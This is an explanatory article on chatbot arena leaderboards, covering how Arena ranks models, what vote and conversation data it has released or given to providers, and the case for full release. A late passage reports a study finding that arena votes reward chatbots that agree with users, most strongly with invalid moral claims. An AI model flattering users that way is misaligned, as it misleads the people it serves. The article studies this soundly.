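# Should chatbot arena data be public? Transparency, gaming and fairness in human-preference leaderboards

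## How a chatbot arena ranks models and what data it produces

A chatbot arena is a website that ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The operator pools the votes into a leaderboard. A high place is worth having. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the largest arena, describes that arena's ranking as the usual measure of models for the press, the industry and academia. Each vote also produces a record of the prompt, the two answers and the visitor's choice. Researchers, model makers and arena operators disagree about who should see those records.

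The largest platform of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Researchers based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in late April 2023 as part of LMSYS, a research organisation. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the site in *Chatbot Arena*, a post that ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from the first week and placed LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, first. They published the votes but withheld the conversations, citing privacy and toxicity. Arena has since become a company. Arena (2026) reported on 22 November that its text leaderboard alone covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

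### Why fixed question sets were not enough

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers, often multiple-choice. They are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. But the questions tend to end up on the open web, where developers get training text, and a model trained on the answers can score well without being very good at the task. Researchers call this contamination. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, gives contamination as one reason for building an arena. It also argues that fixed questions look little like the open-ended requests people make, and that many of those requests have no single right answer.

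Visitors to an arena write new prompts every day, so there is no answer key to leak, and human preference stands in, perhaps imperfectly, for the right answer. In the founding paper, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of battles again, blind, spending three to five minutes on each to check facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Voters may also reward presentation, so LMSYS (2024) introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for answer length and for formatting such as headers, bold type and lists.

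### One battle, from prompt to names

Each comparison is called a battle. Before their first battle, visitors accept terms of use that, according to Chiang and colleagues, include consent to public release of the data. The site suggests no questions, so visitors write their own prompts. The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. Visitors can keep talking to both models if the first answers don't decide their vote. They then vote for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad".

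The platform hides the models' names until the user has voted, which stops people from voting for a brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that a user casts after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking, and the platform draws a new pair of models after each vote, even if the user stays in the same chat.

Some model names are codenames for private variants, which are unreleased models whose scores go only to the provider (the company, laboratory or university that submitted them). Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least a fifth of battles to pair two such models.

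Arena now starts some battles without a user asking for one. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the platform has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026, and has counted those votes since May. Users tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had been answering earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the statistical model behind its scores.

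### From votes to scores

The obvious way to rank models is by the share of battles each one wins. That would flatter a model that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives every competitor one strength number and accounts for whom it played. The idea is old: *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929, with Bradley and Terry rediscovering it in 1952. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

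> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The computer searches for the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

For display, Arena stretches these strengths onto the 400-point scale familiar from chess ratings. One unit of strength becomes 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points, and the formula turns into

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

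A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes a similar platform for image and video models, gives an example of a 100-point lead, with scores of 1,200 and 1,100. 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64% of the time.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. *ArtifactArena* (2026) centres its scale on 1,000 and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) on 1,500, and either choice gives the same predictions. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with an Arena score of 1,527, seven points ahead of the runner-up, which implied an expected win rate of 51%. Its 34-point lead over the fifteenth-placed model implied a rate of 55%.

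Arena adopted this method in December 2023. Before that, it used the Elo system from chess, which updates a rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve with practice, but a released language model mostly stays the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained the switch on those grounds, arguing that the order of the games should not matter when the full history of battles is in one place and the competitors do not change.

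### The margin of error

A score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If a model has won half of its n battles against opponents of equal strength whose scores are already well established, the standard error of its strength is 2/√n. For 3,000 votes that is 0.0365, or about 6 points after multiplying by 173.7, which makes the 95% interval about plus or minus 12 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes, so reducing it to 3 points takes about 12,000. At 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires before it lists a model, the standard error is 11 points.

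How much a seven-point lead means depends on how many votes the models have received. If two models had 3,000 votes each, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 9 points, larger than the lead.

Real intervals follow the same pattern. The sample output of *Arena-Rank*, Arena's open-source ranking package, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124, give or take 6 points, and an earlier preview of the same model at 1,098, give or take 16. In July 2025 Arena also began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles occur, so that frequently shown models do not dominate the fit. Arena says this widened the intervals and produced more ties.

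Arena now shows the uncertainty as a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above its lower bound. In the same sample output, Grok 4 ranks third, with an interval from 1,078 to 1,108. Among the ten models listed there, its rank spread is second to eighth.

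### What has to hold for the scores to mean anything

These intervals account only for random sampling error in the votes. Three other conditions matter in the disputes over Arena's data, and collecting more votes does not help if any of them fails.

The published scores have to be an unbiased report of the results. Each score contains some luck, good or bad, which evens out across many models unless a provider can test several variants and publish only the best scorer, which is called best-of-N selection.

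The models, prompts and voters also have to stay stable. An early case at Arena shows how hard it is to separate their effects. In late 2023 LMSYS found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Users may have preferred the older version, but it had been offline since the summer, so it had faced different opponents and possibly different voters. LMSYS put it back online, collected 1,000 new votes, and found that it still did well.

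Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. A model that left the site early keeps a score based on the older mix of prompts, which makes it less comparable with the scores of models tested later.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Voters became harder to please but did not change their minds about which model was better, and a leaderboard depends mainly on that comparison.

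Finally, the comparisons have to form one connected network. Two models can be compared without ever facing each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents links them. If the models were split into two groups with no battles between them, adding 100 points to every score in one group would fit the votes equally well, so the votes couldn't show how the groups compare. Retirement, the removal of a model from battles, can leave fewer of these links. The rule that every battle includes a public model adds links, because it connects each private variant to the rest of the network.

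### The layers of data

"Arena data" can refer to several things, and a person may reasonably want one of them public and another kept private.

The least detailed layer is vote data, which records which two models were compared and which one the user preferred, without any text. An outsider could use it to recompute the ranking and its margins of error. Arena has published the code for this, and a basic version takes a few lines, but the result reflects only the votes Arena has released.

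Conversation data, which consists of the prompts and the answers, is the layer with the most research value and the most obvious risk to users, who may type in anything. An outsider could use it to study what people ask, check whether voters favour accuracy or polish, and train a model on the kind of prompt that the arena will send next. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, which accompanied the first such collection in 2023, listed training better models among the data's uses, but warned that the set contained offensive conversations and was not meant for training chatbots without filtering.

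The arena also produces metadata about users, such as the time of a vote, the language of the prompt and an identifier for the voter. The identifier allows an outsider to follow the same voter over time, whether to study changing tastes or to look for someone voting repeatedly to rig the ranking. Chen and colleagues used a log that had no text but included a scrambled identifier derived from the voter's network address. They showed that individual voters became harsher over time, and that people who arrived later judged the same models more harshly from their first recorded vote. If the same identifier were attached to conversations, it would link everything one person had asked from that address.

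Arena reports the results of private variants only to the provider. An outsider with those results could compare the variants a provider published with those it dropped, and so measure how much selection had raised the published score. Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to count the variants, but they could not get the scores, so they used simulations and their own test submissions.

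The last layer is the platform's own record of how it filters votes and samples models. According to Arena's changelog, a limit on heavily repeated prompts removes around 10% of votes, and another filter discards conversations labeled as attempts to get a model to reveal its identity (under 4%). Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded voters whose pattern of choices looks statistically abnormal. It also sets each model's sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which the model appears. An outsider could use these records to reproduce the official ranking from the raw votes and to check whether some providers' models get more exposure than others. Without them, someone whose recomputed ranking differs from Arena's cannot easily tell whether the difference comes from a filter, a weight or a mistake.

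### The positions in dispute

Some people want all of these layers public, with personal details removed. Singh and colleagues care more about equal rules. They want Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests, cap the number each provider may test at once, and sample and retire models by the same standard for every provider. Arena favours a limited release, publishing a fraction of its data and sharing conversations with providers when it tests their unreleased models. In its reply to the audit, Arena argued that its testing rules are already equal because any provider may submit as many variants as the platform has room for.

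## What Arena has published and what it gives to model providers

Arena has released data since its first week, but much more slowly than it has collected it. The public could download more than half of the site's votes in July 2023 and about half a percent by June 2026. Model providers get prompts, conversations and test results that the public does not.

### The releases in order

The first dataset to include conversations came out in July 2023 and holds 33,000 battles between 20 models, collected from more than 13,000 users from April to June of that year. Arena says each record contains the two models' names, the full text, the vote, the time, the language, an anonymised user ID and tags for offensive content. The release covered roughly 60% of the approximately 53,000 votes LMSYS had collected by then. LMSYS described such data as expensive and scarce, citing an estimate that Meta had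 spent about $8 million on human preferences for its Llama 2 model without releasing them. It asked anyone who used the models' answers to follow each model's terms of use. In addition to the arena votes, LMSYS released 3,300 expert judgments on a fixed test of 80 questions.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) followed two months later. It contains a million conversations from the arena and from a demonstration site for Vicuna, but no votes. Each conversation comes with a model name, a language tag, moderation results for every message and a flag for redacted personal details. The conversations date from April to August 2023, and about 777,000 are in English. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026), a study of hostility towards chatbots, still uses the dataset.

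Two more general sets of votes followed, which researchers call 55k and 100k after their approximate sizes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) counts 57,477 votes in the smaller one. In April 2025, Arena said in *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) that it had released 1.5 million prompts and 200,000 votes. It had collected more than 3 million votes by then, so less than 7% of them were public.

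The largest and newest set of votes Arena has released is the 140k set, published at the end of July 2025. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives its exact size as 135,634 votes on 53 models, which users cast between 17 April and 24 July 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page lists the licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows any use that credits the source.

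Arena describes the main fields as the vote, both conversations, counts of length and formatting, and tags for categories such as mathematics and code. A session ID links the votes from one continuous conversation, and the longest conversation has 118 votes. The 2023 records had a user ID, but Arena does not mention one in its description of the newer set, so outsiders apparently cannot tell whether the same person came back the next day.

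Arena has also released smaller sets from its specialised leaderboards. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) contains 230,000 conversations about images, including 30,000 battles with votes. *Search Arena* (2025) added 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web, and 12,000 votes. A set from the web development arena has 10,000 battles. In April 2025, after users questioned the score of a Llama 4 variant, Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement about the release.

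Arena's most recent substantial release, on 2 April 2026, was the full history of its leaderboards. It covers ten arenas and gives the category and publication date of every entry. Four of the arenas appear twice, with and without the adjustment for style. The release contains no votes, so readers can't use it to check whether the scores were right. They can follow a model's score over time, or see that the average score of the top five text models has risen from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 since May 2023.

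Arena does not seem to have published a newer set of votes. *Context-dependent agent evaluation* (September 2026) calls the 140k set the latest public release, and *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026) still uses it. Arena's research and product posts up to late November 2026 announce no other set. The public has therefore seen no votes on any model that joined Arena after July 2025.

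### What Arena promised to publish

The LMSYS (2024) policy, last updated in May of that year, set the public share of the vote data at 20%, including prompts and answers. LMSYS said it held back the rest because of the risk of overfitting and benchmark leakage. That reason makes sense for prompts, which a developer could train on, but much less for bare votes, which contain no text.

Arena's releases also fell short of 20%. By April 2025, it had collected 3 million votes and published about 200,000 of them, or roughly 7%.

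Arena rewrote the policy in mid-2025, soon after Singh and colleagues published their audit. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy* it said that from 1 July 2025 it would share "100% of the arena vote data used for the public leaderboard", meaning model identities and votes, so that others could reproduce the ranking. For text, it said only that it might share some prompts and answers where users had consented. Separating votes from text was sensible, because recomputing the basic ranking requires no text. The style-adjusted version also needs counts of length and formatting, but Arena could publish those without the conversations.

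The current policy does not include the promise. In the text dated 30 April 2026, Arena says that it releases "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". In the 2025 text, Arena had said that it released data, without specifying how much, and had concluded that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Arena kept that conclusion in 2026 despite weakening the claim it rests on. The wording was the same in October 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, although by then Arena had tightened other rules, such as those on which models qualify for the leaderboard.

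Arena dropped the promise no later than 30 April 2026, ten months after it took effect, but the exact date is unclear. In its changelog on 18 September 2025, Arena referred readers to the policy for a rule on preliminary scores that is not in the mid-2025 text. Arena had therefore revised the policy by then, though it may have dropped the promise in a later revision. By January 2026, Arena was offering researchers "a portion" of the voting data in its FAQ.

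Arena appears never to have published its full vote data. The 140k set is the only general release of votes since 1 July 2025, and it holds less than 5% of the 3 million votes Arena reported in April. Neither the changelog nor Arena's later announcements mentions a complete file.

Arena's policy, changelog and FAQ don't explain the change either. The closest Arena comes is a statement in the current FAQ that it withholds full conversation logs for "privacy and methodological reasons". But the promise was about votes without text, so the privacy reason hardly applies, and Arena does not say what the methodological reasons are. The statement also doesn't match Arena's own practice, since the 140k set includes full conversations.

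### What providers receive

The most basic way providers get data from Arena requires no data-sharing agreement. When Arena selects a model that runs on its provider's servers, it has to send the user's prompt there to get a reply. The provider immediately sees the prompt and its own model's reply, but not the other model's reply or the user's vote.

How much data a provider collects this way depends on how many models it has in the arena and how often Arena selects them. Singh and colleagues estimated that the two largest recipients had each received about a fifth of all the data. Makers of open-weight models may get none, because when another company hosts the model, the prompts go to that company.

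Some of these prompts contain more than the user's question. Since May 2025, when a user votes and stays in the same chat, Arena has given both of the next models the answer that won the previous round. A provider can therefore receive a rival's winning answer, though without the rival's name. The provider can't be sure the answer won, because after a tie each new model gets the previous answer from its own side of the comparison. About 30% of the votes Arena analysed came from the second round or later.

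Private tests give providers data that live traffic does not. A provider that tests an unreleased model gets the model's score and a set of conversations. Under the policies of 2024 and 2025, it could also get a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Before mid-2025, Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, so a test of that size could give the provider up to 400 records. Arena had run more than 300 private tests by April 2025. If each had collected 2,000 votes and every provider had taken the full 20%, the tests would have supplied 120,000 records, more than half the number of votes Arena had released publicly.

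The 2026 policy has no 20% limit and does not specify how much conversation data a provider gets. A private test runs until the score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Under the policy, Arena could give the provider every conversation from that test or only a small sample.

A less visible change may matter more for fairness. In 2024, LMSYS said the data it gave providers was an early look at a subset of what it would later publish, so providers were only supposed to see it sooner. Arena dropped that commitment from its 2025 policy and has not restored it, so providers can now receive conversations that the public will never see. Outsiders could not have checked whether LMSYS kept the original commitment, because it published no record of what each provider received.

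The older policies also let the provider of a released model request battles that included its model's answers, sometimes with the opponent's name hidden. The 2026 policy no longer mentions such requests, but providers can pay for something similar. In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to AI laboratories, other companies and developers. Buyers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users and a guaranteed delivery time. They also get "representative samples of feedback data" to check the results, though Arena does not say how large the samples are. Arena offers flexible pricing to non-profit institutions and makers of open-weight models. By June 2026 it reported annualised revenue of $100 million.

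When Arena launched the service, it also promised that "key datasets" would remain public. That promise is much weaker than the one that had taken effect eleven weeks earlier, which covered all leaderboard votes.

Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) permits more sharing than any of these channels involves. Under it, the company may give AI developers users' content and other personal information to evaluate, improve and develop their products. "Content" includes prompts, images, votes and records of behaviour, such as whether a user copied an answer. Arena adds that it does not necessarily control what developers then do with the data. It may well share less than the policy allows. Its FAQ says that it removes identifying details before passing conversations on, although prompts sent straight to a provider's server for an answer are a different case. In January 2026 the FAQ's answer about shared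 conversations mentioned only public posting, but the current version also mentions private evaluations with providers.

### Access by agreement for academics

Arena (2026) announced its Academic Partnerships Program in February 2026. The program offers up to $50,000 per project for research on evaluation, ranking, human preferences and safety. Arena reviews proposals every quarter and set the first deadline for 31 March 2026. It says it welcomes work that "rigorously examines existing approaches", which seems to include criticism of Arena's own approaches.

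Arena's offer of money is firmer than its offer of data, which it "may" give to selected projects under an agreement and for a defined purpose. This access could work well for research that needs sensitive data, such as conversations linked to individual voters. It suits an audit less well, because Arena would choose its own auditor and set the terms. A second team could check the results only if Arena gave it the same access.

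### How much of the data is public

Arena does not publish a figure for the share of votes it has released, but adding up the sets gives a reasonable estimate.

| Release | Votes |
|---|---:|
| First conversation set (July 2023) | 33,000 |
| 55k set | 57,477 |
| 100k set | about 100,000 |
| 140k set (July 2025) | 135,634 |
| Vision battles | 30,000 |
| Search | 12,000 |
| Web development | 10,000 |
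| Llama 4 battles | 2,000 |
| **Total** | **about 380,000** |

On 29 June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes. The calculation is then

> 380,000 / 82,000,000 ≈ 0.0046, or about 0.46%

That is one vote in 216. The true share is probably a little lower, because some votes may appear in more than one set and Arena has collected more since June.

The 82 million votes cover every kind of arena, however, and may include votes that no leaderboard counts. The published share is higher for text alone. The four general sets hold about 326,000 votes, or 3.5% of the 9,241,799 behind the text leaderboard in November 2026. This is still far below the 20% of the 2024 policy and the 100% of 2025.

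The public share of conversations is even smaller, at roughly 0.2%. Arena had released 1.5 million prompts by April 2025, and the 140k set brings the total to about 1.6 million. Arena reported 700 million conversations in June 2026.

Most of the decline comes from growth in the number of votes, which has multiplied by about 1,500 since July 2023. The general sets have also become larger, but more slowly. Arena itself can use far more than it publishes. In October 2026, it described training image models on 5 million of its votes, about 13 times as many as it has ever released.

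### What an outsider can recompute

Arena says that anyone can audit the leaderboard, and this is true of the ranking method. In December 2025 Arena released Arena-Rank, the code that calculates the scores on its site, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The package includes the code for reweighting battles and adjusting for style. It replaced older code in the FastChat repository, which Arena says it had not maintained since becoming a company. Arena had changed its weighting and its margins of error in July 2025, so the public code was out of date for about five months.

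The example that comes with Arena-Rank produces a ranking from only the votes in the 140k set. Outsiders can use the other fields to rank models by language or category, or to test the effect of counting only the first vote in each session. Arena ran that last test itself and found that including later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These rankings can only be a loose check on the official scores of July 2025. Each battle involves two models, so the 53 models average about 5,100 battles each. The 95% margin of error for a typical model is about plus or minus 10 points, using the standard error formula given earlier. A large error in the official table would therefore show up, but an advantage of five points probably wouldn't.

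The data are sparse for individual pairs of models. The 53 models form 1,378 possible pairs, with an average of 98 battles each, and the battles are unevenly spread. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, which compares rankings by AI judges, kept only the 65,636 short, single-turn battles with a clear winner. Just three pairs had at least 100 of these battles in English, so the study had to include other languages. *Context-dependent agent evaluation* kept 16 of the 53 models so that each pair would have enough battles.

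Outsiders cannot recompute the current leaderboard because Arena has not published the votes behind it or all of its rules for preparing them. Arena-Rank starts from a table of votes that Arena has already filtered. In 2024 LMSYS said that its method for identifying anomalous users was public, along with the rest of the process. Arena now describes its filters in the changelog, but not always in enough detail to reproduce them. For example, it says it keeps "a limited number of samples" for the most frequently repeated prompts but does not give the number.

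A similar problem applies to the bias corrections that Arena introduced in May 2026 for battles it inserts into ordinary chats. Arena has released no votes from these battles, so outsiders cannot estimate the biases or check that the corrections remove them.

Arena also sometimes changes which votes count. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Outsiders can see from the published history how far each score moved. To judge whether the change was justified, they would need the votes from before and after 1 July, and Arena has released neither.

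## The case for releasing all arena data

The most direct remedy for these gaps would be for Arena to publish all its data. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, who studies language model evaluation at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, proposed this in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* at the start of May 2025, shortly after Singh and colleagues published their audit. His main reason was fairness between providers, although he also expected researchers to benefit.

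### Fairness through equal access

The proposal starts from a distinction between training on the test set and training on the test task. Training on the test set is widely considered cheating, because the developer uses the test questions to train the model. Training on the test task means using data of the same kind as the test, but not the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo regards this as a legitimate way to improve a model. That view is easy to defend for an arena, since a company that wants people to like its chatbot has good reason to train it on records of what people liked.

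Developers openly select training data to match other benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text for training.

On this view, the unfairness comes from unequal access. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google, the two largest recipients, had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them, or an average of about 0.36% each. Arena replied that any provider could have collected as much by the same means. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts that the data helps providers build better chatbots, but doubts that other providers can compete when a few have so much more of it.

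He is also sceptical of limits on how much data one provider may collect, which is what he takes the audit to propose. Providers that already hold a lot of data would keep it, and those with more models in the arena would still gather new data faster. A rich laboratory could also get human preference data elsewhere. A cap might even protect the leaders, since newcomers would have to collect data under tighter rules than the leaders had faced.

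Full release would let every later entrant train on the same arena data as the leaders, including whatever the leaders had already collected, and nobody would have to establish who had received what. It would not correct the scores of models already on the leaderboard, because their providers trained them when access was still unequal.

Dominguez-Olmedo also sees a benefit in every provider training for the arena, because people would then have to ask how much they cared about winning it. The models would still face new prompts, so a high score would still mean that Arena's users liked the model. He writes that people are responsible if they choose to read too much into it.

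### The experiments behind the proposal

The idea of fixing a problem caused by training for the test with more training for the test comes from experiments on fixed question sets. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as chatbots. The models were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

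They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then begin to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer examples into a model's initial training. Newer models scored higher than older ones that had used the same amount of computing. To measure the lead, the researchers fitted this equation:

> accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the compute used in the initial training, c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of a random guess. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

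The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, or fine-tuning. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead almost disappeared.

That result alone does not show that task training caused the lead, so the researchers gave task training to copies of the larger pre-November 2023 models and compared them with the unmodified older models. The copies led by about the same margin as the newer models had, and this gap also closed once both groups had the same further training.

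| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal task training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Task-trained copies of older models over the older models as they were | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal further training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. On two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had almost no lead under the usual scoring, which measures the probability a model assigns to each answer without showing it the list of options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. That lead apparently came from greater skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

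The researchers compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal practice.

Later work supports the method on a wider range of tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%.

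Equal training does not remove every difference between models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained models on one solved example and then on the test questions without the answers. In the second stage, they rewarded whichever answer a model gave most often. Specialised versions of one mathematics model had led the original by an average of 27 points, but this lead nearly vanished after the training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on a stronger model's output, however, stayed ahead.

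Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the earlier method. They fine-tuned one small model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points between sets. Equal amounts of data don't make a comparison fair if some providers have data that suit the test better. This favours releasing the arena's own data over telling small providers to find a substitute.

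These experiments support the proposal only indirectly, because the researchers gave every model the same training, while Arena can only offer every provider the same data. Arena cannot fine-tune the leading closed models without their providers' help, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy. The nearest practical equivalent is to publish the data and let providers do the training.

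Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that direct testing identifies the model that works best now, while testing after equal training identifies the one that adapts best. Most people who consult an arena want to choose a finished chatbot. If a provider used its extra data to produce answers people prefer, its high score is correct for them, even if rivals never had the same chance. Dominguez-Olmedo's argument is therefore stronger as a case for fair competition than as a claim that the leaderboard misleads its readers.

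### What researchers have done with public votes

The scientific case for release does not depend on fairness between providers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of what outsiders can do with the votes. It used Arena's 55k set to examine how many votes would have to be removed to change the model in first place.

Testing every possible removal would take far too long, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes from a set of that size. Huang and colleagues instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. In the Bradley-Terry calculation every vote has a weight of 1, and calculus gives the approximate change in the gap if that weight falls to 0. They sorted the votes by this estimate, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking from the rest. The recalculation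 is exact, so every ranking change they report is real, although the estimate may miss others. Checking first place and the top five took less than three minutes on a laptop-class computer.

Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. Changing the leader took the removal of 28 of 29,845 votes in the vision arena and 18 of 10,501 in the web development arena.

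The method looks for the worst case, which is easiest to find when two models have almost the same score. Its result does not show that the two votes were fraudulent, or that losing any two votes would have had the same effect. Sports rankings can be fragile too. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. By contrast, changing the leader on LMSYS's fixed set of 80 questions required removing 92 of 3,355 expert judgments, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the experts and the carefully written questions, but that set also ranked only six models.

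The method is useful to an auditor because it identifies the votes responsible. Both votes recorded surprising defeats for GPT-4-1106-preview, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. The researchers could then read the conversations, and an AI judge, GPT-5.1, considered both votes atypical of what users would prefer. An auditor with only the vote data could have found the two defeats, but could not have checked whether the voters had a good reason.

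Only Arena has the votes needed to run this check on the current leaderboard. Announcing how many votes each top position depends on would be useful and would expose no conversations, but readers would have to take the result on trust.

Researchers also use the public votes to test the assumptions behind the ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined models from the 2023 set and found that voters preferred GPT-4 to each of the others more often than not. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single order from best to worst, but the results among the other models did not fit one. Chance may explain some of the exceptions, since the full set averages only about 174 battles per pair of models. A larger release would help to show which exceptions are due to chance.

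Other questions can be answered only with the text of the conversations. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied whether people's votes teach chatbots to flatter them. They took 12,759 Arena battles in which the user had made a claim and had an AI model grade how far each answer agreed with it. The more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of battles and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of this gap is harmless, because users are often right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap rose to 23.4 points. In another dataset, whose annotators came from five countries, it was slightly negative, at −2.3 points.

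This finding complicates the idea that training on arena data simply gives people what they want. A provider that trained on every vote might teach its model to approve of users' bad moral arguments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for such patterns and rebalancing it before training. The public can do this with published conversations but not with those that providers receive privately.

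Alternatives to arena data can be hard to find. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a study of how citations affect the choices of people and AI judges, found only two suitable datasets. Dominguez-Olmedo likewise notes that large sets of preferences from real users are scarce.

### How equal would the contest become?

Even with full release, providers would still see new prompts first, through the live traffic to their models. If Arena published monthly, a newcomer would be about a month behind on the newest prompts. Under Arena's current practice, the public was sixteen months behind by late November 2026. The published records would also include the rival's answer and the vote, which live traffic lacks.

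A single release would become less useful as the arena changed. The share of prompts in English had already fallen sharply by early 2025, so a model trained on the first release would be poorly prepared for later users. The proposal therefore works only if Arena keeps publishing data. Older data could still be useful. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models on the MMLU practice questions, the newer models' lead on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag questions fell to about one point, even though the practice questions came from other tests. Chen and colleagues also found that voters' choices between models were stable, which suggests that older votes may remain informative.

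The objection about money is harder to answer. Dominguez-Olmedo argues that Arena's collection is so large that any extra data a rich laboratory buys would have "diminishing value". He gives no measurement to support this, and the collection was not clearly large enough to make it true. Two months after his proposal, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) described reward models, which learn to predict the answer people will prefer, trained on 26 million curated pairs. That is about eight times the number of votes Arena had collected by April 2025, and nearly three times the number behind its text leaderboard in November 2026.

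Companies with popular chatbots may not need to buy votes. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback found in ordinary conversations, without asking anyone to compare two answers, and these models performed about as well as conventional reward models or better. Private reward models can also be much better than public ones. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary model correctly predicted which answer people preferred in 74% of 195 coding comparisons on arena prompts, compared with 57% for a public model. The gap may come from better data or from a better underlying model.

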